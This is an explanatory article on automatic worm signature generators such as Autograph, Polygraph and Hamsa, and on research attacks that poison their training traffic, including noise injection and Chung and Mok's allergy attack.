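# Poisoning automatic worm signatures: polymorphic worm signature generation and the allergy attack

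## Worms, signatures and training data that an attacker can write

Automatic worm signature generation uses a program to study captured network traffic and write the rule that blocks a new worm, without a human analyst. Researchers built several such systems between 2003 and 2008. By 2006 other researchers, and in one case the builders themselves, had worked out how to use them against their owners. The systems are vulnerable because their training data is network traffic, which anyone on the internet can send.

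A worm is a program that spreads by itself from host to host over a network by exploiting a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider take control of the machine. Unlike a virus, it doesn't need anyone to open an attachment. The earliest worms were benign. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center wrote five of them for chores such as posting announcements. The first malicious worm to do wide damage was 99 lines of code that Robert T. Morris released on 2 November 1988, which brought computers across the United States to a halt. Later worms spread much less far until the summer of 2001.

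### What an intrusion detection system does

An intrusion detection system (IDS) searches the traffic entering a network for known patterns, usually at the gateway between an organisation and the internet. It searches each flow, which is the content of one network connection, reassembled from packets. The system reassembles them because searching each packet separately would miss a pattern split across two.

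A signature is a rule over the bytes of a flow. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) uses about the simplest kind, a port number and a string of bytes. The port number identifies which service on the receiving machine the traffic is for (80 for the web). A flow matches if it goes to that port and contains the string anywhere.

A toy worm might attack web servers with requests that all contain the string "xyzzy". The signature "port 80, contains xyzzy" would catch every copy, but it would also catch a message to a web forum about the 1970s computer game in which "xyzzy" is a magic word. That message is a false positive, a normal flow that the signature matches. A false negative is a worm flow that the signature misses, and the worm's author could produce many of them by changing the string, provided the attack still worked without it. A longer string would match fewer forum messages but miss more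 variants of the worm. Kim and Karp describe this as a general tension, in which reducing one kind of error often increases the other.

The administrator decides what the IDS does when traffic matches a signature. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) lists the usual options: raise an alarm, block later traffic from the sender's address, or cut off the rest of the flow. If the IDS only raises an alarm, a false positive takes an analyst a few minutes to check. If it blocks traffic, a legitimate order or email is lost, and resending it fails because the same bytes match again. On a site with a million legitimate requests a day, a signature that wrongly matches one in a thousand would block a thousand requests a day. *Polygraph* notes that people often consider false positives the more harmful kind of error, and it sets the threshold for one of its signature types accordingly.

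### Why hand-written signatures came too late

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye published details of the flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server that the Code Red worm would later exploit. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly, because every copy probed the same list of addresses. A variant that chose its addresses properly at random began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, more than three weeks after the patch was released. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that this variant infected more than 359,000 hosts in under 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new infections a minute. The spread stopped at midnight only because the worm's author had programmed it to stop. The patch did little to help during the outbreak. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports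 that the worm infected even Microsoft's own update site, and that many machines were reinfected while their owners were trying to patch them.

When Slammer appeared in January 2003, the number of infected hosts initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that pace, one infected host would become some 65,000 in a little over two minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 hosts, and that over 90 percent of all vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its bandwidth allowed, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply.

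Within an hour, many sites were dropping all traffic to the port that Slammer used, but Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest of these filters went up long after the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect. The filters relieved the congested links but did nothing to limit the spread. They also caused unusually little disruption, since hardly any critical traffic used that port. Had Slammer attacked web servers, the same measure would have cut off the web, and Moore and colleagues thought this denial of service could have done more harm than the worm. A signature can in principle avoid this problem by removing the worm's requests from a busy port and letting the rest through. But experts wrote signatures by hand from recorded traffic, typically hours or days after a worm's release.

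How quick a defence would have to be is a question that Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), took up by simulation. Their starting point is the standard equation for an epidemic among randomly mixing individuals. If i is the fraction of vulnerable hosts that the worm has infected, then

di/dt = β i (1 − i), with β = rN / 2³².

Here r is the number of addresses each infected host probes per second, N is the number of vulnerable hosts, and 2³² is the number of possible internet addresses, so N/2³² is the chance that a random probe reaches a vulnerable host. Growth is exponential while i is small, then slows as more of the worm's probes hit hosts it has already infected.

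With values modelled on Code Red (360,000 vulnerable hosts, 10 probes a second) and an ideal defence that reaches every host at once, signature-based filtering held the worm to 1 percent of vulnerable hosts if the filtering began within two hours. Blocking the addresses of infected machines had to begin within 20 minutes to achieve the same result, because each new victim needs a new entry on the list, whereas one signature covers every copy of an unchanging worm. Against a worm that sends 1,000 probes a second, signature filtering had to begin within about two minutes. When only the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, no reaction time was short enough to keep a worm that sends 100 probes a second below 18 percent of vulnerable hosts.

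The two-hour figure may be a little too short for Code Red itself, because the equation with these values gives an initial doubling time of about 14 minutes, much shorter than the 37 minutes observers measured. This makes little difference to the conclusion, since the same study takes 24 hours as a fair lower bound on the time motivated specialists need to develop and deploy a remedy, and even a two-minute response would have been late against Slammer.

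The study's favourable figures for signatures assume that the worm is not polymorphic, meaning that its bytes do not change from one infection attempt to the next. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that filtering by signature could block innocent traffic, but they think this "unlikely for well-chosen signatures". That is reasonable enough when an expert chooses the signatures, but less obvious when a program derives them from whatever traffic it receives.

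### Why it takes a classifier to train a classifier

A signature generator produces signatures from captured traffic without a human analyst. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song treat signature generation as a classification problem, much like spam filtering, and divide it into stages.

An initial classifier, a slow or imprecise detector, sorts unlabelled flows from a monitoring point into two pools. The suspicious pool holds the flows it labels as probable worm traffic, and the innocuous pool holds those it labels as normal. A learner builds signatures from features that are common in the suspicious pool and rare in the innocuous pool, which is also used to estimate how often a signature would match by mistake. In these systems, a feature is usually the presence of a token, a contiguous string of bytes. In the toy case, "GET" (the word that opens most web requests) and "xyzzy"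 are both common in the suspicious pool, but "GET" is also common in the innocuous pool and "xyzzy" is rare there, so the learner selects "xyzzy". The IDS then applies the signature to all the traffic that follows.

Filling the two pools already requires a classifier. Newsome and colleagues argue that generating signatures is still useful because this first classifier is unfit for everyday use, for one of two reasons. The first is that it may be too slow. Systems such as TaintCheck and Vigilante monitor a server program as it runs and detect very accurately whether a flow has taken control of it, but they slow the server down significantly. A busy site can therefore run them only on a sample of its traffic.

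The first classifier may also be too crude. Autograph counts failed connections because a worm that probes at random will try many addresses that don't exist. Once an outside address has failed to reach more than a set number of internal addresses, Autograph treats every successful connection from it as suspicious for the next 24 hours. If the owner of an infected computer visits the protected website during that time, those visits are added to the suspicious pool too. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a worm that carries a list of targets never scans, so its flows can be classified as innocuous. Kim and Karp deliberately chose a naive test to show that their generator could produce good signatures in spite of it. This works because the test is based on how the sender behaves, while the learner uses what the flows contain, so a few wrongly labelled visits need not share any distinctive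 string with the worm.

Newsome and colleagues consider a signature good if it can be matched at the full speed of the link, misses no worm flows and matches very few normal flows, if any. The learner must also produce it from a reasonably small number of worm samples, because the worm keeps infecting machines while samples are collected. An attacker can therefore do damage just by making the learner wait for more samples. Early in an outbreak, though, worm traffic stands out less from the background, and Kim and Karp found that a generator that aims to publish early is more likely to mistake normal traffic for the worm.

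### A malicious teacher

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues write down the standard version of the learning problem. The learner has training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), here flows with their labels, and a family F of candidate rules. It picks the rule with the smallest total error on the examples:

f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how far the rule's answer is from the label. Doing well on old examples is a reason to expect good results on new ones only if the new ones come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity. A worm's author can break it at will, by sending one sort of flow while the system is learning and another sort afterwards.

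Proofs that a learning algorithm will converge quickly on an accurate rule tend to assume either that the samples' features are random or that a helpful teacher has chosen samples that make the rule easy to learn. With worms, the attacker writes the samples, so Newsome and colleagues describe the teacher as malicious.

An attacker can corrupt the training data in several ways. Most directly, the worm's author can pad infection attempts with strings that serve only to mislead the learner. The attacker can also send flows that are not infection attempts but that fool the initial classifier into placing them in the suspicious pool. The innocuous pool can be manipulated in the same way, and it may in any case be out of date or contain worm flows that the initial classifier missed. A more accurate initial classifier reduces mislabelling but does not prevent padding, because a padded worm flow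 is correctly labelled as a worm.

To take over a server, a flow must contain the bytes that trigger the vulnerability, and the attacker can't choose those bytes freely. For many vulnerabilities, a sound signature therefore exists even when everything else in the worm varies, though a learner may not find it among the decoys. Newsome and colleagues assume, in the defender's favor, that the generator keeps its old samples and adds new ones to them. A generator that started afresh with each batch might never find a correct signature, because the attacker could mislead it every time.

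### Sorting the attacks

Barreno and colleagues also proposed classifying attacks on learning systems along three axes, with network intrusion detection as their running example.

The first is influence. A causative attack changes what the system learns by altering its training data, for example by slipping crafted flows into the suspicious pool. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and studies the trained system. The attacker might send a series of requests and note which ones return "Request denied" to learn what the system lets through.

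The second axis, the security violation, is the kind of failure the attacker wants. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, as when an IDS learns to ignore a known exploit. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes effectively unusable. Barreno and colleagues count both false negatives and false positives among these errors, but their example involves only false positives. In it, an IDS rejects so many legitimate web connections that the administrator may have to switch it off.

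The third axis, specificity, is a continuum from targeted to indiscriminate attacks. A targeted attacker wants to get one particular exploit through or disrupt one particular service, such as the order page of a single shop. An indiscriminate attacker is satisfied with any exploit that gets through, or any disruption.

The allergy attack induces a signature generator to produce signatures that match normal traffic, which makes it a causative attack on availability. A worm author who misleads the generator so that later copies of the worm evade detection mounts a causative attack on integrity. Either attack can be narrow or broad. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a later paper on another kind of learner, still divides attacks into causative and exploratory ones.

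Barreno and colleagues also warn about online learners, which keep training as new data arrives. Such a system is designed to change its rule over time, so an attacker has a chance to steer the changes, and gradual steering may be hard to detect. A signature generator almost has to be an online learner, because it must stop worms that have not yet been written when it is installed.

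## How a signature generator works, from captured traffic to rule

Early signature generators looked for one long string present in every copy of a worm. A polymorphic worm may have no such string, so the later generators Polygraph and Hamsa combine several short ones.

### Collecting suspicious flows

The simplest collector is a honeypot, a decoy machine. It has no legitimate users, so every flow it receives goes into the suspicious pool. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues describe a stricter, two-layer version in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*. The outer layer consists of real machines. When a worm infects one of them, the system redirects that machine's outgoing traffic to a layer of simulated machines and records it there, so stray connections that infect nothing stay out of the pool.

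Autograph's initial classifier detects scanning by counting failed connections. Other systems have no such classifier and count strings. A string that many machines send to many others probably belongs to a worm.

Singh, Estan and colleagues (2004) point out in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* that a honeypot helps only if the worm attacks it early. Scan detection misses worms that take their targets from a victim's address book. Counting repeated content covers both cases, but it also picks up other popular content.

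### Two systems that look for one long string

In *Honeycomb*, Kreibich and Crowcroft added a signature generator to honeyd, a program that simulates machines on unused addresses. When a message arrives, Honeycomb compares it with stored messages from earlier connections to the same port and finds the longest string of bytes it shares with each. If the string exceeds a minimum length, it goes into a signature. Honeycomb periodically writes its signatures in the formats of Bro and Snort, two open-source intrusion detection systems.

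Kreibich and Crowcroft reported on 24 hours of running Honeycomb on an unfiltered home cable connection, where the honeypot captured 224 KB of traffic. Honeycomb produced 25 signatures that contained strings from flows, with an average length of 136 bytes. These included precise signatures for Slammer, after six hits, and Code Red II, after three. But Honeycomb has no innocuous pool, so it cannot estimate false positives. Kreibich and Crowcroft warn that long byte sequences that are a normal part of some protocols could mislead it. In a footnote, they also limit their claim about worms to non-polymorphic ones.

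EarlyBird, a system that Singh and colleagues built at the University of California, San Diego, computes a short numerical fingerprint for 40-byte strings in each packet. To keep up with the traffic, it tracks only about one in 64 possible strings. When a string passes a threshold of three occurrences within a minute, EarlyBird moves it to a second table, where it counts the different addresses that send and receive the string. At 30 senders and 30 receivers, EarlyBird reports the string and can write a Snort rule that drops every packet containing it.

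EarlyBird filters out harmless strings by counting sender and receiver addresses, where other systems use a pool of innocuous traffic. In ten minutes of recorded campus traffic, a threshold of two senders and two receivers let through more than 1,000 strings. A threshold of 30 left five or six, of which two came from live worms. The others were harmless, and a whitelist (a list of strings the system must never report) removed them. The stricter threshold slows detection. EarlyBird needed up to five seconds to find Slammer with it, compared with one second at the lower setting.

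The whitelist was essential. In longer runs, more than 99 percent of the false positives were header strings from email and web traffic, in over 2,000 combinations. Singh and colleagues note that automatically blocking a significant part of web traffic "could have disastrous consequences".

### What a polymorphic worm cannot change

Every worm known in 2004 had at least 400 bytes of unchanging content, according to Singh and colleagues, so an unchanging 40-byte string was easy to find. But worm authors didn't have to leave that content unchanged. Virus authors already disguised their code routinely, and anyone could download software that did this.

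In *Polygraph*, Newsome and colleagues argue that a worm has less freedom to vary than a virus, which can be scrambled entirely, because the worm must keep the bytes that trigger the vulnerability. They examined more than fifteen known vulnerabilities and found that nearly all required some fixed content in any working exploit.

A polymorphic worm flow typically has four kinds of content:

- Protocol framing, the words or codes that make the server treat the flow as a certain kind of request. The server runs the faulty part of its code only for that kind of request, so the framing has to be there.
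- A value that takes over the program. Many exploits send more data than the server has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites the address of the instruction to run next. The new address has to lead to the attacker's code, and only a few values will do.
- Free bytes, also called wildcard bytes, which can take any value without affecting the attack.
- The worm's own code, encrypted with a different key in each copy, and a short routine that decrypts it. Good disguising software rewrites the routine each time as well.

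The invariants come from the framing and the address, and they are short. One exploit that Newsome and colleagues studied attacks the Apache web server. Its invariants are "GET", "HTTP/1.1", the header name "Host:" twice, and two to four bytes of an address. The words occur in ordinary web requests. The address bytes are unusual, but so few that they appear by chance in uploaded files, and the researchers found them in normal traffic. A single string therefore either misses copies of the worm or matches unrelated traffic.

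Combining invariants helps only if a worm has several. One older worm needed no fixed framing, so its only invariant was the address. Perdisci and colleagues add that if the framing and the address can each take many values, a worm may have no invariants. No signature made of byte strings would catch such a worm reliably.

### Polygraph's three kinds of signature

Polygraph first extracts tokens. It finds every string of at least a minimum length that occurs in at least K of the n flows in the suspicious pool, and discards strings that occur only inside longer ones. If "HTTP" is a token, "TTP" becomes one only if it also appears in at least K flows outside "HTTP". Polygraph ignores everything else in the flows and can build three kinds of signature from the tokens.

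A conjunction signature is a set of tokens, and a flow matches if it contains all of them, in any order. When all the flows in the suspicious pool come from the same worm, the signature is the set of tokens that appear in every one of them.

A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order. Polygraph finds the order by aligning two flows so that matching bytes line up, then aligning the result with the next flow, and so on. An alignment earns 1 point for each matching byte and loses 0.8 for each gap between matching stretches. The penalty is there because scattered matches mean little. Newsome and colleagues give the example of "oxnxexzxtwox" and "ytwoyoynyeyz". The longest sequence the two share is o, n, e, z, with gaps between the letters, which scores 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6. The unbroken string "two" scores 3. A random text of 1,000 bytes has a 54.8 percent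 chance of containing the four scattered letters in order, but only about 6 chances in 100,000 of containing "two". (The paper prints this last figure as 0.0000595 percent, but 0.0000595 is the probability itself.)

A Bayes signature gives each token a score and adds the scores up. For token i, let tᵢ be the fraction of suspicious flows that contain it and sᵢ the fraction of normal flows that do. The score is

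λᵢ = log(tᵢ / sᵢ),

and a flow matches if the scores of the tokens it contains add up to more than a threshold θ. A token that is equally common in both pools scores zero. One that occurs in every worm flow and in a hundredth of normal flows scores 2, with logarithms to base 10. Adding the scores assumes that tokens occur independently of each other, which is why statisticians call this method naive Bayes. Polygraph also assumes that a flow is as likely to be a worm as not, because the true proportion is hard to determine and changes constantly.

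The administrator chooses the highest acceptable false positive rate. To set the threshold θ, Polygraph tries different values on both pools and picks one that misses as few suspicious flows as possible without exceeding that rate on the innocuous pool.

A token may be absent from the innocuous pool only because the pool is small, so Polygraph also estimates sᵢ from the frequencies of individual bytes in normal traffic, taking into account which bytes tend to follow which. This second estimate is higher for "www.obscuresite.com" than for a jumble of letters of the same length, even if neither was ever recorded. Polygraph uses the higher of the two estimates to reduce the risk of false positives.

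### A worked example

Suppose the suspicious pool holds four flows from a toy worm, with invariants in capitals and free bytes in lower case:

```
GETaeXYipoQZu
GETrXYtsmQZdd
GETlnkXYwQZhv
GETbXYcfgjQZo
```

With a minimum token length of two bytes, the only tokens are GET, XY and QZ. The innocuous pool holds 1,000 normal requests. All contain GET, 20 contain XY and 10 contain QZ. One request contains both XY and QZ, with QZ first. In the token-subsequence signature, ".*" stands for any run of bytes.

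| Kind of signature | Signature | Normal requests matched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common string | GET | 1,000 |
| Conjunction | GET, XY and QZ, in any order | 1 |
| Token-subsequence | GET.\*XY.\*QZ | 0 |
| Bayes, at most 1% false positives | GET 0, XY 1.7, QZ 2.0; threshold 1.9 | 10 |
| Bayes, at most 0.5% false positives | the same scores; threshold 2.0 | 1 |

All five signatures match every worm flow. The longest common string is useless because it would block the whole site. The Bayes signature's threshold depends on how much error the administrator will accept. With a limit of 1 percent, a threshold of 1.9 is acceptable, and any request containing QZ matches. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the threshold must be at least 2.0, so a request must contain both XY and QZ to match.

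Now the initial classifier mistakenly puts a normal request, "GETnewsitems", in the suspicious pool. GET is the only token in all five flows, so the conjunction signature shrinks to GET and matches everything. The token-subsequence signature fails in the same way. The Bayes signature hardly changes. XY and QZ now occur in 80 percent of the pool instead of all of it, and their scores drop to 1.6 and 1.9.

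### Separating worms from noise

Innocuous flows in the suspicious pool are called noise. To cope with noise, Polygraph sorts the suspicious pool's flows into clusters before it builds conjunction or token-subsequence signatures. Each flow starts as its own cluster. For every pair of clusters, Polygraph computes the signature they would have if merged and estimates its false positive rate on the innocuous pool. It merges the pair with the lowest rate, then repeats. It stops when every merger would produce an unacceptable signature or only one cluster is left. Polygraph then publishes the signatures of clusters with at least three flows.

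In the toy case, merging two worm flows gives a signature that matches one normal request in 1,000. Merging a worm flow with "GETnewsitems" gives the signature GET, which matches every normal request. The generator therefore groups the four worm flows together and leaves the normal request in its own cluster, which is too small to produce a signature.

The procedure is greedy. It takes the best merger available at each step and never undoes one, so two unrelated flows that happen to resemble each other may merge early and spoil later mergers. Newsome and colleagues accept this risk because trying every grouping would take far too long. Even the greedy version must compute a number of signatures that grows with the square of the number of flows.

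### How Polygraph performed

No polymorphic worms were available to test, so Newsome and colleagues made their own from three real exploits. Two attack web servers (Apache and the smaller ATPhttpd), and one attacks BIND, which looks up internet names. The researchers filled all the free bytes and code bytes with random values. This simulates perfect disguising software and made the test harder than the disguising tools of the time would have.

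For normal web traffic, the researchers used recordings from the network edge of Intel's research laboratory in Pittsburgh. They used five days of traffic (45,111 flows) as the innocuous pool and a later ten-day recording (125,301 flows) to measure false positives. For BIND, they split a day's traffic from a busy name server, using 500,000 flows as the innocuous pool and a million to measure false positives. They ran each experiment five times and reported the second-worst result.

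With only worm flows in the suspicious pool, no signature in the comparison missed a worm. The false positive rates were:

| Signature | Apache worm | BIND worm |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common string | 92.5% | 0.3279% |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Token-subsequence | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Bayes | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

The researchers found the best single string only by trying them all, and they propose no way for a program to find it. The Apache percentages also come from very few matches. Of 125,301 flows, the best single string matched ten (0.008 percent), the conjunction signature three, and the token-subsequence signature one. Signatures with several tokens clearly do better than the longest string, but the conjunction and token-subsequence signatures differ by only two flows.

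The Bayes signatures did no better than the best single string because, as in the toy case with the 1 percent limit, one token was enough to pass the threshold. In the BIND signature, the address bytes alone scored 4.33, above the threshold of 4.22. The researchers had set a maximum false positive rate of 0.001 percent, but the signature's rate was more than twice that on later traffic, where the address bytes were more common than in the innocuous pool.

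Polygraph found the correct signature whenever it had at least three worm flows. With only two, it always included strings that the flows shared by coincidence, so the signature missed every other copy of the worm.

Polygraph's noise experiments combined five worm flows with up to 50 normal ones, so that noise made up as much as 91 percent of the suspicious pool. The conjunction and token-subsequence signatures caught every copy of the worm at every noise level. The Bayes signature did so until noise passed 80 percent, then missed every copy. It failed at that point because Polygraph considered only tokens that occurred in at least a fifth of the pool for Bayes signatures, and beyond 80 percent noise the worm's own tokens fell below that threshold. Lowering the threshold would let Bayes signatures tolerate more noise but would admit more coincidental tokens.

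Heavy noise produced signatures that matched normal traffic. With 50 noise flows in the Apache experiment, the conjunction and token-subsequence signatures caused about 1 percent extra false positives, and the Bayes signature caused about 10 percent. On a site with a million legitimate requests a day, 1 percent would mean 10,000 blocked requests. Newsome and colleagues suspect that their innocuous pool, which came from a fairly small site, was not varied enough to show that these signatures were too broad. In the BIND experiment, where the pool was much larger, only the Bayes signature caused extra false positives.

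The noise in all these experiments consisted of normal flows picked at random. Perdisci and colleagues later showed that 50 percent noise can be enough to defeat Polygraph if an attacker designs the noise.

Polygraph handled a mixture of worms without special difficulty. Given five flows each from the Apache and ATPhttpd worms, clustering produced a separate signature for each worm, while Bayes produced one that matched both. Speed was more of a problem, because with clustering Polygraph took up to ten minutes to process 25 samples, and Slammer had infected most of its victims within ten minutes. Without clustering, Polygraph needed less than 10 seconds for 100 samples.

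Newsome and colleagues advise generating all three kinds of signature and using whichever appears to make the fewest errors. A token-subsequence signature is normally the most specific, but if a worm can rearrange its invariants, the signature keeps only those that appear in a consistent order and may be broader than a conjunction signature.

### Hamsa's greedy search

*Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi and colleagues, 2006) presented a faster generator that doesn't use clustering. Its signatures are multisets of tokens, which are like conjunctions but also count repeats. A signature for the Apache worm can require "Host:" to appear twice. Hamsa ignores the order of tokens because an attacker could mislead a learner that relied on order by scattering extra copies of the invariants among the free bytes.

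Li and colleagues define the task as finding the signature that covers as much of the suspicious pool as possible while keeping its false positive rate below a limit ρ. Without noise this is easy, because the answer is whatever all the flows have in common. They prove that with noise the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. To make it tractable, they assume that the worm's invariants are fairly rare in normal traffic.

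The assumption sets a series of limits u(1), u(2), and so on, up to u(k\*), where k\* is the largest number of invariants allowed for. The invariants are ordered with the rarest first, and each later one is the invariant that is rarest in combination with those before it. The first i invariants must occur together in at most a fraction u(i) of normal flows. In one example, u(1) is 0.2 and u(2) is 0.08, so at least one invariant must appear in no more than 20 percent of normal flows, and some pair must appear together in no more than 8 percent.

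Hamsa builds its signature one token at a time:

1. Start with an empty signature.
2. At step i, consider every token that would keep the signature's false positive rate at or below u(i). Add the one that leaves the signature matching the most suspicious flows.
3. Stop when the false positive rate falls below ρ, or after k\* steps.

A final stage adds any other tokens shared by all the suspicious flows that the signature matches. This makes the signature more specific, and it still matches all of those flows.

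In the toy pool of five flows, with u(1) = 0.15, u(2) = 0.075 and ρ = 0.005, GET covers every flow but also occurs in every normal request, so the u(1) limit rules it out. XY and QZ each cover four flows, and if ties go to the rarer token, Hamsa picks QZ. Its false positive rate of 1 percent is still above ρ, so Hamsa adds XY, which lowers the rate to 0.1 percent. The final stage then adds GET. The result is the same as Polygraph's conjunction signature, and Hamsa produces it without having to identify which flow was noise.

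A fixed limit on false positives can lead to odd choices. If the limit is 2 percent, a signature that covers 71 percent of the pool with 1.5 percent false positives beats one that covers 70 percent with 0.3 percent, although most administrators would prefer the latter. The working version of Hamsa therefore builds candidate signatures of different lengths and picks the one with the highest score:

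score = −log₁₀(δ + FP) + a × COV + b × LEN

FP is the false positive rate, COV is the share of the suspicious pool that the signature covers, and LEN is a length term that only breaks ties. The researchers set δ to 0.000001, a to 20 and b to 0.01. One extra percentage point of coverage then adds 0.2 to the score, while cutting false positives from 1.5 to 0.3 percent adds about 0.7, so the second signature scores higher.

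### How Hamsa performed against Polygraph

Li and colleagues tested Hamsa on five polymorphic programs. They took the Apache and ATPhttpd worms from the Polygraph experiments, made a polymorphic version of Code Red II, and generated two more with the disguising tools CLET and TAPiON. They checked each signature against 5,000 fresh samples and 16 GB of normal web traffic. None of the signatures missed a sample. Three had no false positives, while those for CLET and TAPiON matched 0.06 and 0.18 percent of the web traffic.

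Hamsa still found the right signatures when noise made up as much as 70 percent of the pool, but above 50 percent it sometimes produced an additional signature from the noise. These extra signatures stop no worms, and they matched 0.09 percent of normal traffic on average and 0.7 percent at worst. Li and colleagues consider those rates low enough to publish the extra signatures with the others. On the site with a million requests a day, one of them would block about 900 normal requests a day on average and 7,000 at worst.

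The number of samples Hamsa needs depends on how the worm fills its free bytes. Ten flows, with 20 percent noise, were enough for the Apache, ATPhttpd and Code Red II worms. The CLET and TAPiON samples contained fragments of English words, and a signature generated from 10 to 50 flows could include one by coincidence. One such signature missed 5 percent of the worm's copies because they lacked the fragment. The researchers recommend 100 flows for an unknown worm, whereas Polygraph needed only three when the free bytes were random.

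Hamsa was 64 to 361 times faster than Polygraph when both ran in the same programming language with the same token-extraction routines. The gap widens as the pool grows, because Polygraph compares pairs of flows, while Hamsa goes through a list of tokens. An optimised version of Hamsa processed 500 suspicious flows in six seconds, with the normal traffic already loaded into memory.

Li and colleagues also constructed a case in which clustering fails with only 1 percent noise. A worm has three invariant tokens and comes in three variants, each with four decoy tokens of its own. All the tokens are equally rare in normal traffic. The pool holds 99 copies of each variant, plus three normal flows that each contain one variant's decoys. Polygraph first groups the identical copies. Merging two variants would then give a signature of three tokens, while merging a variant with the normal flow that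 shares its decoys would give one of four. Polygraph chooses the second merger because four equally rare tokens match less normal traffic than three, and the resulting signature consists of decoys. Hamsa avoids this error because each invariant appears in 297 of the 300 flows and each decoy in only 100.

In a practical version of this test, they added 40 tokens from normal traffic to each copy of the ATPhttpd worm, using different tokens in different copies. The pool held 50 flows, half of them noise. Polygraph's signature missed every copy of the worm, while Hamsa's was correct. The test used only one worm and two trials, and the tokens came from the noise flows in the pool itself, which a real attacker could only approximate.

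### What Hamsa guarantees

Hamsa also comes with a proof, which according to Li and colleagues was the first for a generator of this kind. Let α be the share of the suspicious pool that really is worm traffic, and let σ be the sum u(1) + u(2) + … + u(k\*). If the worm has k\* invariants that respect the limits, the signature matches at least

1 − σ(1 − α)/α

of the worm flows in the pool, whatever the attacker puts in the free bytes.

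At every step of the search, a true invariant is available that would keep all the worm flows matched so far. Hamsa chooses another token only if it matches at least as many suspicious flows. Some of those flows may be noise, but at most a fraction u(i) of the noise can match, because the signature must stay within the limit and the proof assumes that noise resembles normal traffic. Step i can therefore lose no more worm flows than that amount of noise, and adding up the losses gives the formula.

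With limits of 0.2, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, σ is 0.35. The signature then misses at most 1.84 percent of the worm flows if the pool has 5 percent noise, 3.89 percent with 10 percent noise, and 8.75 percent with 20 percent. The bound rises to 35 percent at 50 percent noise, and above roughly 74 percent noise there is no guarantee. In the experiments, Hamsa did much better than these bounds, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker would need to know α precisely to cause the worst case.

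The proof also depends on conditions that the attacker may be able to break. The invariants have to be as rare as the limits require. The researchers support this with their five test programs, all of which worked even with a first limit of 0.08, but five programs say little about vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. They list four further assumptions about what the attacker cannot do:

- choose which copies of the worm reach Hamsa;
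- choose which of those copies the initial classifier recognises;
- change how often tokens occur in the normal traffic used for training;
- choose which normal flows the initial classifier mistakes for worms.

They suggest drawing the innocuous pool of normal traffic from randomly chosen periods, so that an attacker cannot know when to send misleading flows. They offer no remedy for the last assumption, and acknowledge that the noise injection attack of Perdisci and colleagues could invalidate it. They leave open how to design a classifier that would withstand this attack.

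## The allergy attack: making the defence block legitimate traffic

Hamsa's guarantee assumes that attackers cannot choose which normal flows the initial classifier mistakes for worms. But attackers could do this with several generators of the time by sending the flows themselves. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) used two machines and pieces of ordinary web requests to make Autograph produce signatures that would block those requests.

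This is the allergy attack, which they define as a form of denial of service: the IDS applies the bad signatures and drops normal traffic. The attacker can only influence the generator by sending it flows, and a crafted flow has to meet two conditions:

- The system classifies the flow as suspicious and uses it to generate signatures.
- The resulting signature is the one the attacker wants.

Suppose an attacker wants to make a shop's order page unreachable. Ordinary requests for the page would fail the first condition, because they don't look suspicious. Random junk sent to a honeypot would meet the first condition but fail the second, because customers never send that junk.

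Chung and Mok consider the allergy attack a more pressing problem than polymorphism. A generator that misses a polymorphic worm is useless but harmless, while one that blocks customers causes damage itself. They also think the attack takes much less effort to prepare than an effective polymorphic worm, and its effects can last longer than those of other common denial-of-service attacks. Flooding a server works only while the traffic continues, but a bad signature keeps blocking requests until someone removes it.

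### Earlier warnings

Barreno and colleagues had described this kind of attack in theory earlier the same year. Chung and Mok point out that signature generators give the attacker an extra way to attack. Many learning algorithms start from a fixed list of features, but a signature generator first has to find its features in the traffic, where an attacker can plant them.

The papers on three generators also briefly warned of such attacks. EarlyBird's designers wrote that attackers might deliberately trigger the worm defence to make it block legitimate traffic containing the same string. Kim and Karp warned that attackers might deliberately send innocuous traffic to Honeycomb's decoy machines, and they expected Autograph and EarlyBird to face the same threat as knowledge of their deployment spread. Nemean's designers, whose generator also learns from decoy machines, called intentional pollution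 a problem for any automatic method and left it for future work. The proposed remedies were ways of checking a signature before using it. Chung and Mok knew of nobody who had tried the attack on a real system.

In a related attack that was already known, the attacker fakes port scans from someone else's address so that networks that block scanners will block that person. Kim and Karp note that fake scans could also bring an innocent sender's traffic into Autograph's suspicious pool. They suggest answering each probe and counting the sender as a scanner only if it completes the connection, which a sender using a false address normally can't do. This would protect innocent third parties, but it would not stop an attacker who scans openly from machines they control.

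### How Autograph chooses a signature

Chung and Mok tested Autograph because it was one of the very few generators they could get to run. Autograph fills its suspicious pool with the successful connections of scanners and handles each port separately. Every ten minutes or so, it checks whether a port has collected enough suspicious flows to generate signatures. It then works only with those flows and, unlike Polygraph and Hamsa, never estimates how often a candidate signature would match normal traffic.

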